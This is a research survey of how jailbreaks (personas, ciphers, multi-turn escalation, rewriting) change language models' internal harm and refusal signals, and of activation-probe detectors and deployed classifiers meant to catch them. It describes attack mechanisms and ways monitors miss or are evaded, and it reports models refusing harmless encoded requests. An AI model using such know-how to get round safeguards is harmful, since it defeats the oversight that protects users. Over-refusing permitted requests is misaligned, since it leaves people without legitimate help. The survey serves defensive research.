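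Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector, often from a different type, at every token. They repeated the test after removing the vector's component along a harm direction, and again with a random vector. These are the average shares of jailbreaks that still worked:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
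| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A vector from one jailbreak blocks nearly all the others. In most of these models, much of that effect depends on the harm component, but in MPT almost none of it does. The Llama 2 figures come from only 37 jailbreaks, because few attacks worked on that model.

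Ball and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks make most of the models represent requests as less harmful. They measured the harm signal at the end of the whole instruction, after any jailbreak text that follows the request, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the strong harm signal that Chowdhury and colleagues found at the request. Because activations near the end of the instruction may encode refusal, Ball and colleagues also tried a second harm direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drop in the harm signal was then smaller in every model except MPT. Part of what they call harm suppression may therefore be a weaker tendency to refuse.

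The size of the drop in the harm signal also did not predict how often an attack worked. Two attacks that surround the request with distracting material lowered the signal most, but one of them worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. An evil-confidant persona lowered it less in Qwen but worked on 96% of requests.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector may also push the model towards refusal in general, if the vector points partly away from refusal. Such a push could block almost any attack. In Qwen, where subtracting the vectors blocked nearly every attack, it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points.

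### Probes that fail on a new type of attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five models. Their probes used the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed, rather than whether the request was harmful.

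When training and test data contained the same attack types, the probes were at least 70% accurate in Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B and above 80% in the other three models. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. The probes transferred consistently well only in Ministral 8B, which had little safety training. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

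One jailbreak's vector can block another jailbreak even when a probe fails to transfer between them. As an invented example, suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is the refusal signal, and the model refuses if it exceeds 2. The second rises only under attack A, and the third only under attack B. A plain harmful request is at (4, 0, 0).

| Prompt | Activation | Model | Prediction of a probe trained on A |
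|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, weak version | (3, 1, 0) | Refuses | Fails |
| Attack A, strong version | (1, 3, 0) | Complies | Succeeds |
| Attack B, weak version | (3, 0, 1) | Refuses | Fails |
| Attack B, strong version | (1, 0, 3) | Complies | Fails (wrong) |

The strong attacks have vectors (−3, 3, 0) and (−3, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.5, near the values that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting A's vector from the strong version of B gives (4, −3, 3), and the model refuses again. But a probe trained to separate the two versions of A with the widest margin predicts that an attack will succeed when the second number exceeds the first. This never happens under B, so the probe always predicts that B will fail. Although both attacks lower the refusal signal, the probe relies partly on a feature that only A has.

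The probes may also have learned to recognise the type of attack. Against Ministral, the most successful attack worked more than 90% of the time, while the median attack worked 26%. A probe could use these differences to predict success without detecting what makes a particular prompt work, which would not help with an unfamiliar attack.

Another experiment by Kirch and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks do have something in common. They used the probes to guide changes to the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. The changes made the models comply more or less often, depending on their direction. A small neural network guided the changes more effectively than a linear probe. Something the probes learned from jailbreaks therefore also affects compliance with harmful requests without a jailbreak, even though the probes' predictions do not transfer well between attacks.

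### Attacks spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, no single message has to contain the whole harmful task. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* covers three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through a network of fictional characters connected to it. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and carry out the conversation.

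The harm signal separated attacks from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It also worked best when the model received the full conversation, and AUROC generally fell when the model received only the current message or the conversation compressed into one message. The study concludes that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

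However, as the study acknowledges, later messages may state the harmful goal more openly. The signal would then grow because the content has changed, not because the model has become better at detecting harm despite the framing. The harmless conversations were also ordinary dialogues that didn't use the attacks' framing, so a probe could separate them from the attacks partly by the attacker's style.

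The study also reports that the refusal signal was less stable than the harm signal, but it measured refusal only indirectly. Its "refusal-related" direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks at the end of the last user message, with success judged from the model's final answer. This direction varied more across models and attacks than the harm direction did, and it separated its two groups less well. Distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones is probably harder than distinguishing attacks from harmless dialogues, so the difference in stability is weak evidence about refusal itself.

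The harm directions from the three attacks were not very similar either, and X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to the other two. A direction from one attack could still detect another attack moderately well, so different directions do not rule out a shared component.

These measurements don't cover the model's own replies. The study describes earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), who found that Llama-3-8B's activations on its final reply moved towards those of harmless text as Crescendo turns accumulated. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, found that the harm signal returned during the reply in single-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only five hand-built attacks on one model. If their result holds more widely, a gradual conversation may weaken the harm signal in the reply even when it is strong in the user's last message.

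### Which attacks leave the content unchanged

The evidence that an attack affects only the framing is strongest for personas and roleplay wrappers, which can leave the request's words and most of the harm signal intact. Optimised suffixes also keep the request's words, but the published results show less clearly how they affect the harm signal.

Code obfuscation changes how the model represents the content. Before the model replies, the harm signal is close to that of a harmless prompt, although the model can still work out the task, as it can with some ciphers. PAIR's rewriting has a similar effect on the harm signal in Llama, but not clearly in Qwen. Persuasion seems to act more like a persona prompt in Qwen2, where most successful prompts still register as harmful.

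In rewriting and persuasion attacks, a lower harm signal may also mean that the request has become less harmful. For example, the earlier request for three ways to keep bread fresh could become a question about why bread goes stale and how bakers slow the process. The answers would overlap, but the tasks differ, so a model should represent them differently. Researchers need to check that the task is still the same before attributing a change in the harm signal to framing.

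Judging the reply against the original request is a partial check. The automated grader that Kirch and colleagues used counts an attack as successful only if the reply carries out the original harmful behaviour, not if it merely discusses it. Chua and colleagues calculate attack success rates by averaging scores on a five-point scale. The scale gives partial credit to replies that engage with the subject without fully serving the harmful purpose, so an attack can score fairly well by getting the model to do a milder task.

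Even a strict grader examines only the reply, which may include harmful detail that the rewritten prompt did not ask for. A more direct check would be to have someone who has not seen the original request read the rewritten prompt and describe the task. If that description does not match the original request, the attack has changed the content as well as the framing.

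## Ciphers, code and other languages

A roleplay wrapper leaves the request's words in the prompt, but a cipher replaces them. The model's first layers then receive tokens for scrambled letters or strings of numbers, and later activations represent the task only if the model decodes those tokens. Researchers therefore need to know whether and when a model decodes a request before they can test whether it represents the content separately from the framing.

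| Decoding | Where a harm probe could find the content | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nowhere | It cannot carry out the task |
| While reading | In the prompt, before the reply | It can refuse from the first word |
| Only while writing | In the reply | It can start to comply before it represents the task |

The code-based attack that Chua and colleagues tested seems closest to the last row, because its harm signal was low before the reply and rose somewhat during it.

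### Before and after a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compared the same probe on a model that could not read a cipher and on copies that could. (This is not the *JailbreakScope* group.) The probe was linear and was trained on Llama-3.1-8B to detect conversations that seek dangerous biological information. In training, its score was the average over the eight 16-token windows that looked most harmful, so a single alarming word could not decide the result.

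They then encoded users' messages with five ciphers that substitute letters, reorder them or turn them into numbers. Llama could not read any of the five, and the probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64. They trained a copy of Llama on each cipher, using encoded everyday conversations and examples that explained the encoding. The probe, which was not retrained, then reached 0.97 to 0.99, close to its score of 0.999 on plain text.

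Only the model changed between the two tests, while the probe and the ciphers stayed the same. If the probe were responding to how the ciphers looked, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve. Once the model can decode a message, its activations apparently distinguish harmful from harmless content in much the same way as they do for plain text. This is good evidence for a stable contrast, the second of the three senses of separation.

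It is less clear how much of that contrast reflects harm rather than subject matter. Even in plain text, the probe did worse on harmless prompts full of biological terms, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. It also misclassified questions about a game that simulates epidemics as harmful. So when a model has learned a cipher, the probe may be detecting a dangerous subject as well as a dangerous intention.

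*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studies a related risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. An attacker can train a model to understand a cipher and answer harmful requests written in it. The model may still refuse the same requests in plain English. A commercial moderation filter, which checks only the text, caught at most 0.2% of the encoded harmful requests.

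The study's own monitor was a linear probe on layer 32 of Llama-3.1-70B, trained on activations from many fine-tuned copies. It detected every harmful request in the four ciphers used for training and 96.8% to 99.5% in three others, one of them from a family not used in training. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved them greatly.

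That seems to conflict with the result from He and colleagues, whose probe needed no cipher examples. The different measures may partly explain the conflict, because a cipher could shift all the scores without changing their order, which would lower a detection rate but not the AUROC. The probes also read different layers and tokens in different models.

Another possible reason is that the added cipher examples taught the 70B probe to detect ciphers, because the benchmark contains no harmless encoded requests for the attacked models. The shared-wrapper control described earlier would test this.

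The range of ciphers a model can read also changes as models improve. In the same study, the gap between reasoning in plain text and in cipher shrank as models grew larger. The researchers dropped two stronger ciphers because even the 70B model could not write harmful answers in them, but they expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers.

### A word assembled only while writing

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) follows up on a circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the previous month. For that study, researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of learned features, then traced which features contributed to each word of a reply. One prompt asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless phrase.

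When the request was plain, features for the weapon combined with the verb "make" to activate features for making bombs. These activated features for harmful requests, and Claude refused. The trace showed that when the word was hidden, Claude began its reply with the decoded word before it had understood the request. Separate groups of features each pushed the output towards one or more letters, and their combined effect favoured the whole word. Claude never put the letters together internally before writing them.

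Claude also did not refuse immediately after writing the word. Two features linked to harmful requests or refusal were active at that point, but at only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels for the plain request. Claude then began its answer by rephrasing the request, and the features for making bombs rose to roughly 80% of their level for the plain request. It gave some harmful information before refusing at the start of the next sentence.

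The researchers suspected that the model had represented the weapon but had not connected it to the verb. To test this, they strongly activated a "making bombs" feature at the decoded word, and the model could then refuse at once. Activating features for the word in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, so decoding the most alarming word of a request is not enough to make the model refuse.

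The follow-up examined an easier version in which the word's letters were spaced out. Claude assembled the word while reading and refused. But the verb had little weight in the trace, so the researchers changed the question to how to *detect* a bomb. Claude refused that too, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. Claude answered the same harmless question in full when the word was hidden in initials.

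Decoding the word early therefore led Claude to refuse, but not to judge the task correctly. The researchers speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse, though they found no direct evidence for this. They call the follow-up preliminary. It covers a handful of prompts, and the tracing method does not explain why the model's attention connects some words and not others.

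### Harmless requests in the same encoding

A test that used only harmful requests would have counted the spaced-out version as a success. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that this is a general problem with evaluations of encoded prompts. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each request appeared in plain text and in an encoding that swaps letters for lookalike characters, inside a short template announcing the encoding. Their main measure is the harm gap,

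$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $r$ is a refusal rate.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain gap (points) | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
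| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The four models' refusal rates on encoded harmful requests are within 8 points of one another, and Llama looks safest. Their refusal rates on encoded harmless requests differ by as much as 69 points, and Llama refuses nearly all of these requests, so its 99% refusal rate does not show that it recognised any harm.

In a separate test, the models could decode most of the lookalike text, and they decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, so poor reading does not explain these gaps. Mistral could decode nothing in a second encoding, which changes the style of the letters, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. It would therefore have scored perfectly on a test with only harmful requests. Llama could read that encoding and had a gap of 18 points, so its complete loss of discrimination does not extend to all encodings.

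Zhang and colleagues also put the template, which announces that the text is encoded, around unencoded requests. This alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. It made almost no difference for Qwen, and the gap narrowed only when the characters changed. Much of Llama's apparent failure to handle encoded content is therefore a reaction to framing.

Leaving out a harmless control can also hide improvement. Between the first and last stages of Tülu's safety training, its refusal rate for encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to be statistically clear. Its refusal rate for encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points. Of 11 earlier papers on attacks that transform the input, Zhang and colleagues found only one that measured how often harmless transformed prompts were refused or flagged as unsafe.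 *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, included a harmless control, but it was a single prompt.

In these figures, the judge model also counted replies as refusals if they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other models labelled a sample of the replies and classified about half or more of the judged refusals as replies of this kind. Removing replies that repeated the encoded text barely changed the harm gaps for the lookalike encoding, but some of the remaining "refusals" may be confused answers rather than decisions to decline.

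### A probe that recognised its training prompts

When Llama refuses everything, it may no longer represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the difference without using it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fitted a harm direction on plain prompts and applied it to the encoded versions. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all four models. They later withdrew the result because they had fitted the direction on plain versions of the same prompts they tested it on.

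A difference-in-means direction shows why this matters. Let $e_i$ be the part of prompt $i$'s activation that is peculiar to that prompt, and suppose the direction $r$ comes from $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts. Each $e_i$ then enters $r$ with a weight of $1/n$, positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. If the peculiarities of different prompts are nearly perpendicular,

$$\langle e_i, r\rangle \approx \pm\frac{\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{n},$$

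with a plus sign for harmful prompts and a minus sign for harmless ones. A model that can decode the encoded version may produce an activation that still contains much of $e_i$. The prompt then gets a score with the correct sign even if $e_i$ has nothing to do with harm.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the fitting, AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, lower than the same models' scores on new plain prompts. Length could account for part of even these scores, since the harmful requests were longer on average and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. The lower scores suggest that the encoding degrades the harm signal, but Zhang and colleagues leave the question open because they had only 100 prompts of each kind and did not intervene on the activations.

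He and colleagues used separate datasets for training and testing, so this flaw should not affect their cipher results. But their models had been trained extensively on each cipher, and a clear harm signal after such training does not show that an ordinary model has one for text it can barely read.

### Separating language from content

Translation also changes the words of a request, but decoding is less of an obstacle because models already handle common languages well. Translations offer a simple way to estimate content and framing separately, because the same content is available in many languages.

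Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, used a collection of sentences translated into many languages. For each language $l$, they averaged a layer's activations over all the sentences to get a vector $v_l$. They then averaged across the set of languages $L$ and subtracted:

$$c = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} v_l, \qquad r_l = v_l - c.$$

For example, suppose the English average is (4, 1) and the French average is (4, −1). The content vector $c$ is then (4, 0), and the language vectors are (0, 1) for English and (0, −1) for French. The vector $c$ represents the average content of the whole collection, not of any one sentence. To estimate a single request's content this way, researchers would have to average over translations of that request.

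Sterz and colleagues wanted to stop models from answering in the wrong language. To switch an answer from one language to another, they added the difference between the two languages' vectors, scaled to a fixed length. When a question asked for an answer in a different language, this raised the share of Llama 3.1's lines in the requested language from 33% to 94%. In a separate test on translated multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the unsteered model's.

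The evidence that content survives a change of language is weaker. On the first set of questions, correct answers in the requested language rose only from 17% to 25%, so most of the answers that steering moved into the right language must have been wrong. Those questions may have been harder, or the steering may have damaged the content. In one published example, the content did change. Llama was asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French. It named Proxima Centauri in German without steering and, correctly, the Sun in French with steering.

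The circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a cleaner example on a smaller task. The model completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in three languages, using many of the same features each time and some specific to the language. The researchers could change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") or the language, and the output changed accordingly while the other two stayed the same. That meets the standard of independent editing, although changing the operation required features at six times their normal strength.

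Such results have encouraged the view that middle layers use a shared representation and that language matters mainly near the input and output. Sterz and colleagues' steering experiments partly support this view, since leaving out the earliest layers or some of the late ones did the most harm in Qwen2.5. But Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found language-specific information at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier trained to tell about 200 languages apart had an average F1 score of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the layer (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1).

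In another test, Martins and Dunn averaged the activations of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences separately. In the layers reported in detail, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language, even though the three sets were translations of one another. They conclude that language is the main factor organising the activations. The test cannot establish that, because a sentence's content is the same whichever average it is compared with. In the invented example, an English sentence at (9, 1) is closer to the English average than to the French one, although its content has moved it much further than its language has. Language can therefore be identified from the activations at every layer without displacing the content that the languages share.

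For harmful requests, it matters more whether the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays the same across languages. He and colleagues trained a version of their probe on English conversations only. Its AUROC was 0.9988 on new English conversations and 0.9966 on conversations in other languages. Adding other languages to the training data raised the score on those languages only to 0.9974. That score pools all the other languages, so it could hide a much weaker result in a language the model handles poorly.

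## Detectors that read harm or framing from activations

The harm signal in a model's activations often persists when a request is framed as roleplay or translated into another language, so a detector can read that signal and ignore the framing. A detector can also look for unusual framing, whatever the content. Both designs reuse activations that the model already computes when it reads a prompt, so they need much less computation than a guard model, which is a separate language model that screens the text.

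### Detectors of harm

Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, classifies a request by whether the activation at its last token is closer to the cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of persuasion prompts, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. All of these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and report that it was particularly good at recognising these as harmless.

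Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses the activity that persists in attention heads during successful attacks. It measures each head's output along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, before the reply begins, and standardises the result against ordinary prompts. The detector uses only components whose scores on harmful and ordinary prompts overlap by less than 0.3. It averages the $m$ highest scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

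Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no model training, but they used labelled prompts to choose the threshold. The detector also relies on far more than the few persistent heads. In Llama-3-8B, it averages 875 of 1,055 candidate components. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include something besides one score per head.

The detector was tested on ten benchmarks, which the paper describes as half harmful and half harmless. Scores are macro-F1, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The detector averaged 0.888 in Llama-3-8B, slightly above the guard models WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877), and between 0.752 and 0.860 in six other models. On one set of automated attacks, the detector in Llama-2-7B scored 0.797, while checking whether the model refused scored 0.832. The detector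 also flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, which is high but below the 67% that Llama-3-8B itself refused.

SIREN, from Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, uses every layer. It averages each layer's activations over all the tokens, then trains a linear probe on each layer with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. The entries with the largest weights become that layer's "safety neurons". SIREN multiplies their values by a layer weight

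$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of layer $\ell$'s probe on validation data. The best layer thus gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small neural network then classifies the weighted values from all layers together. Few entries are needed. With only 571 of 32,706 entries in Llama-3.2-1B, average F1 was 84.0 out of 100, compared with 85.7 when SIREN used them all.

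Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same four base models. SIREN averaged 85.6 to 86.7 on seven benchmarks, while the guard models averaged 70.7 to 83.4. But SIREN was trained on other examples from those benchmarks, which probably helped. It still outperformed the guard models on a benchmark of harmful reasoning that it was not trained on. These tests measure general harm detection, so they don't show how well SIREN recognises harm inside a jailbreak wrapper.

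In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak for a small probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They used only the benchmark's plainly worded prompts and left out the jailbreaks, so this score doesn't measure how well the probe handles jailbreaks. On two other datasets, the same kind of probe scored 82.7% and 83.5%.

### FrameShield's anomaly score

FrameShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues built on ReDAct's framing vectors, flags prompts whose framing differs from that of harmless prompts. It works in five steps:

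1. Collect the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench, and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are the axes along which harmless framings vary, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each axis.
2. For a new prompt with framing vector $v_f$, measure the distance from the mean along each axis in standard deviations: $z = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(v_f - \mu)$.
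3. Set aside the $r$ axes with the most variation, which together account for 80% of the variance.
4. Add up the squares of the other coordinates: $s = \sum_{k>r} z_k^2$.
5. Flag the prompt if $s$ is above the 95th percentile for harmless framings.

In an invented example, framing vectors have three coordinates with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The first accounts for 80% of the variance, so FrameShield leaves it out. If harmless framings follow a normal distribution, the sum of the squares of the other two coordinates has a 95th percentile of 5.99.

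| Distance from the harmless mean | In standard deviations | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8.5, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 + 4 = 8 | Yes |

The first prompt is much further from the mean, but almost all of that distance is along an axis where harmless framings vary widely. FrameShield therefore detects prompts that differ from the mean in ways harmless prompts rarely do, and what counts as unusual depends on which harmless prompts it starts with.

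One version, FrameShield-Last, reads the model's final layer. The other, FrameShield-Crit, reads the layer in the second half of the model that best separates 125 harmless from 125 harmful calibration prompts, so it needs some harm labels.

### Results against JBShield

Farzam and colleagues' main comparison is with *JBShield* (2025), which combines the two designs by checking the activations for both a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept. The table shows accuracy on GoalFrameBench. For the last column, FrameShield-Crit's harmless reference prompts came from some categories of goal, such as fraud, and its test prompts came from others.

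| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | FrameShield-Crit, new goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
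| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

FrameShield-Crit is more accurate than JBShield on every model, and FrameShield-Last is more accurate than JBShield on all but Llama-2-7B. But JBShield has a higher F1 score than FrameShield-Crit on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B (0.75 against 0.69 on both).

FrameShield's advantage is less clear on the original attack prompts that GoalFrameBench was built from. FrameShield-Last had higher accuracy than JBShield in six of the eight models, but lower F1 in six. In Mistral-7B, for example, its accuracy was 0.92 and its F1 was 0.64, while JBShield scored 0.88 on both. The methods may also have been tested on different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 and F1 of 0.75 are consistent with a test containing only harmful prompts, but FrameShield's scores are not.

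FrameShield's accuracy on new goal categories fell from 0.94 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 in Vicuna-13B, although it rose in three other models. The two drops count against Farzam and colleagues' argument that FrameShield should work on any goal because it uses only the framing. It is also doubtful that framing alone explains the results, because many of GoalFrameBench's harmless prompts use the same scenarios as the harmful ones, and a detector that used only the scenario could not tell them apart. Some of FrameShield's success may come from information about the goal that remains in ReDAct's framing vectors, or from differences in how GPT-4.1 wrote the two kinds of prompt.

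Results from JBShield suggest that signals of harm and framing are both useful. Its companion defence strengthens the toxic concept in the activations and weakens the jailbreak concept. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the defence didn't strengthen the toxic concept, and 13% when it didn't weaken the jailbreak concept. Weakening the jailbreak concept mattered more in Vicuna-13B, while strengthening the toxic concept mattered more in Mistral-7B.

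### What each design misses

A harm detector misses a harmful request when the activations it reads contain little sign of harm. This happens when the request is in a cipher that the model has not decoded, and it happened with PAIR's rewritten requests in Llama. A detector can also raise false alarms on harmless requests about dangerous subjects.

A framing detector can work without recognising the harm, but it may miss a plainly worded harmful request because the framing isn't unusual. Missing such requests matters little if the model reliably refuses them, but it is a serious problem if someone has removed the model's refusals.

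Genuine requests for fiction are harder for a detector to classify. One harmless prompt in GoalFrameBench asks for a chapter of a novel in which colleagues work out how to get home safely after drinking. Other prompts present a harmful request as coming from a novelist. A detector that responded only to framing would flag both kinds of prompt or neither.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 50,000 are harmless fiction or roleplay, and uses two hypothetical detectors. The harm detector catches 75% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. The framing detector catches 90% of harmful requests in wrappers, but also flags 30% of harmless fiction and 5% of plain requests.

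| Requests | Number | Harm detector flags | Framing detector flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a wrapper | 800 | 600 | 720 | 540 |
| Harmful, plain | 200 | 150 | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless fiction or roleplay | 50,000 | 500 | 15,000 | 150 |
| Other harmless requests | 949,000 | 9,490 | 47,450 | 475 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | | **7%** | **1.2%** | **47%** |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99% of the prompts flagged by the same harm detector would actually be harmful. A good score on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary users a detector would block.

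The figures in the last column are calculated as if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Requiring both to flag a request removes most of the false alarms but lets 452 of the 1,000 harmful requests through. Another option is to screen requests with a detector that uses little compute and has a low threshold for flagging, then have a more accurate detector check only the flagged requests.

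### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic uses this two-stage design in the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe. It looks for requests and replies that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects, with all the layers joined into one long vector $\psi_t$ for each token $t$. In training, the probe's score is an average over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word has less effect:

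$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right).$$

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may start innocently, and an ordinary probe would learn to flag the innocent part too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score. If the score is −3 in the innocent part and 3 in the harmful part, their relative weights are about 0.002 and 0.998, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a conversation that stays harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

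The probe keeps running while the model writes its reply. This helps with content an attacker has disguised or split up in the prompt, since the model may put it back together while answering. It also helps with attacks where the harm signal rises only during the reply, as Chua and colleagues found with code.

If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too. The final score combines the two:

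$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated with each other than the scores of two text classifiers were, which suggests the activations add information that a separate text classifier misses.

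Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for jailbreaks. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
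| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

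The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier published version, but its own rebuild of that earlier system refused only 0.073%. The two exchange-based systems without a probe refused less often than the one with a probe. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it takes little compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. It had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank it confidently above the other two exchange-based systems. At the single exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing.

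Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse, drawing on work by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes in their experiments used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken only from the user's input. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because many harmful requests closely resemble legitimate work on defending computer systems.

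Probes trained on short inputs had particular trouble with long ones. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 9,980 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.99, almost the same as if there were no harmful tokens. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score, which here is 5. It does this for each of several learned scoring directions and adds up the maximums.

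Their best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error was even lower when the probe decided the clear cases and left the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars were wide. In Anthropic's system, a high probe score leads to a second check, whereas here a very high score is enough to flag the prompt.

Attackers can also adapt their prompts to evade a detector, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

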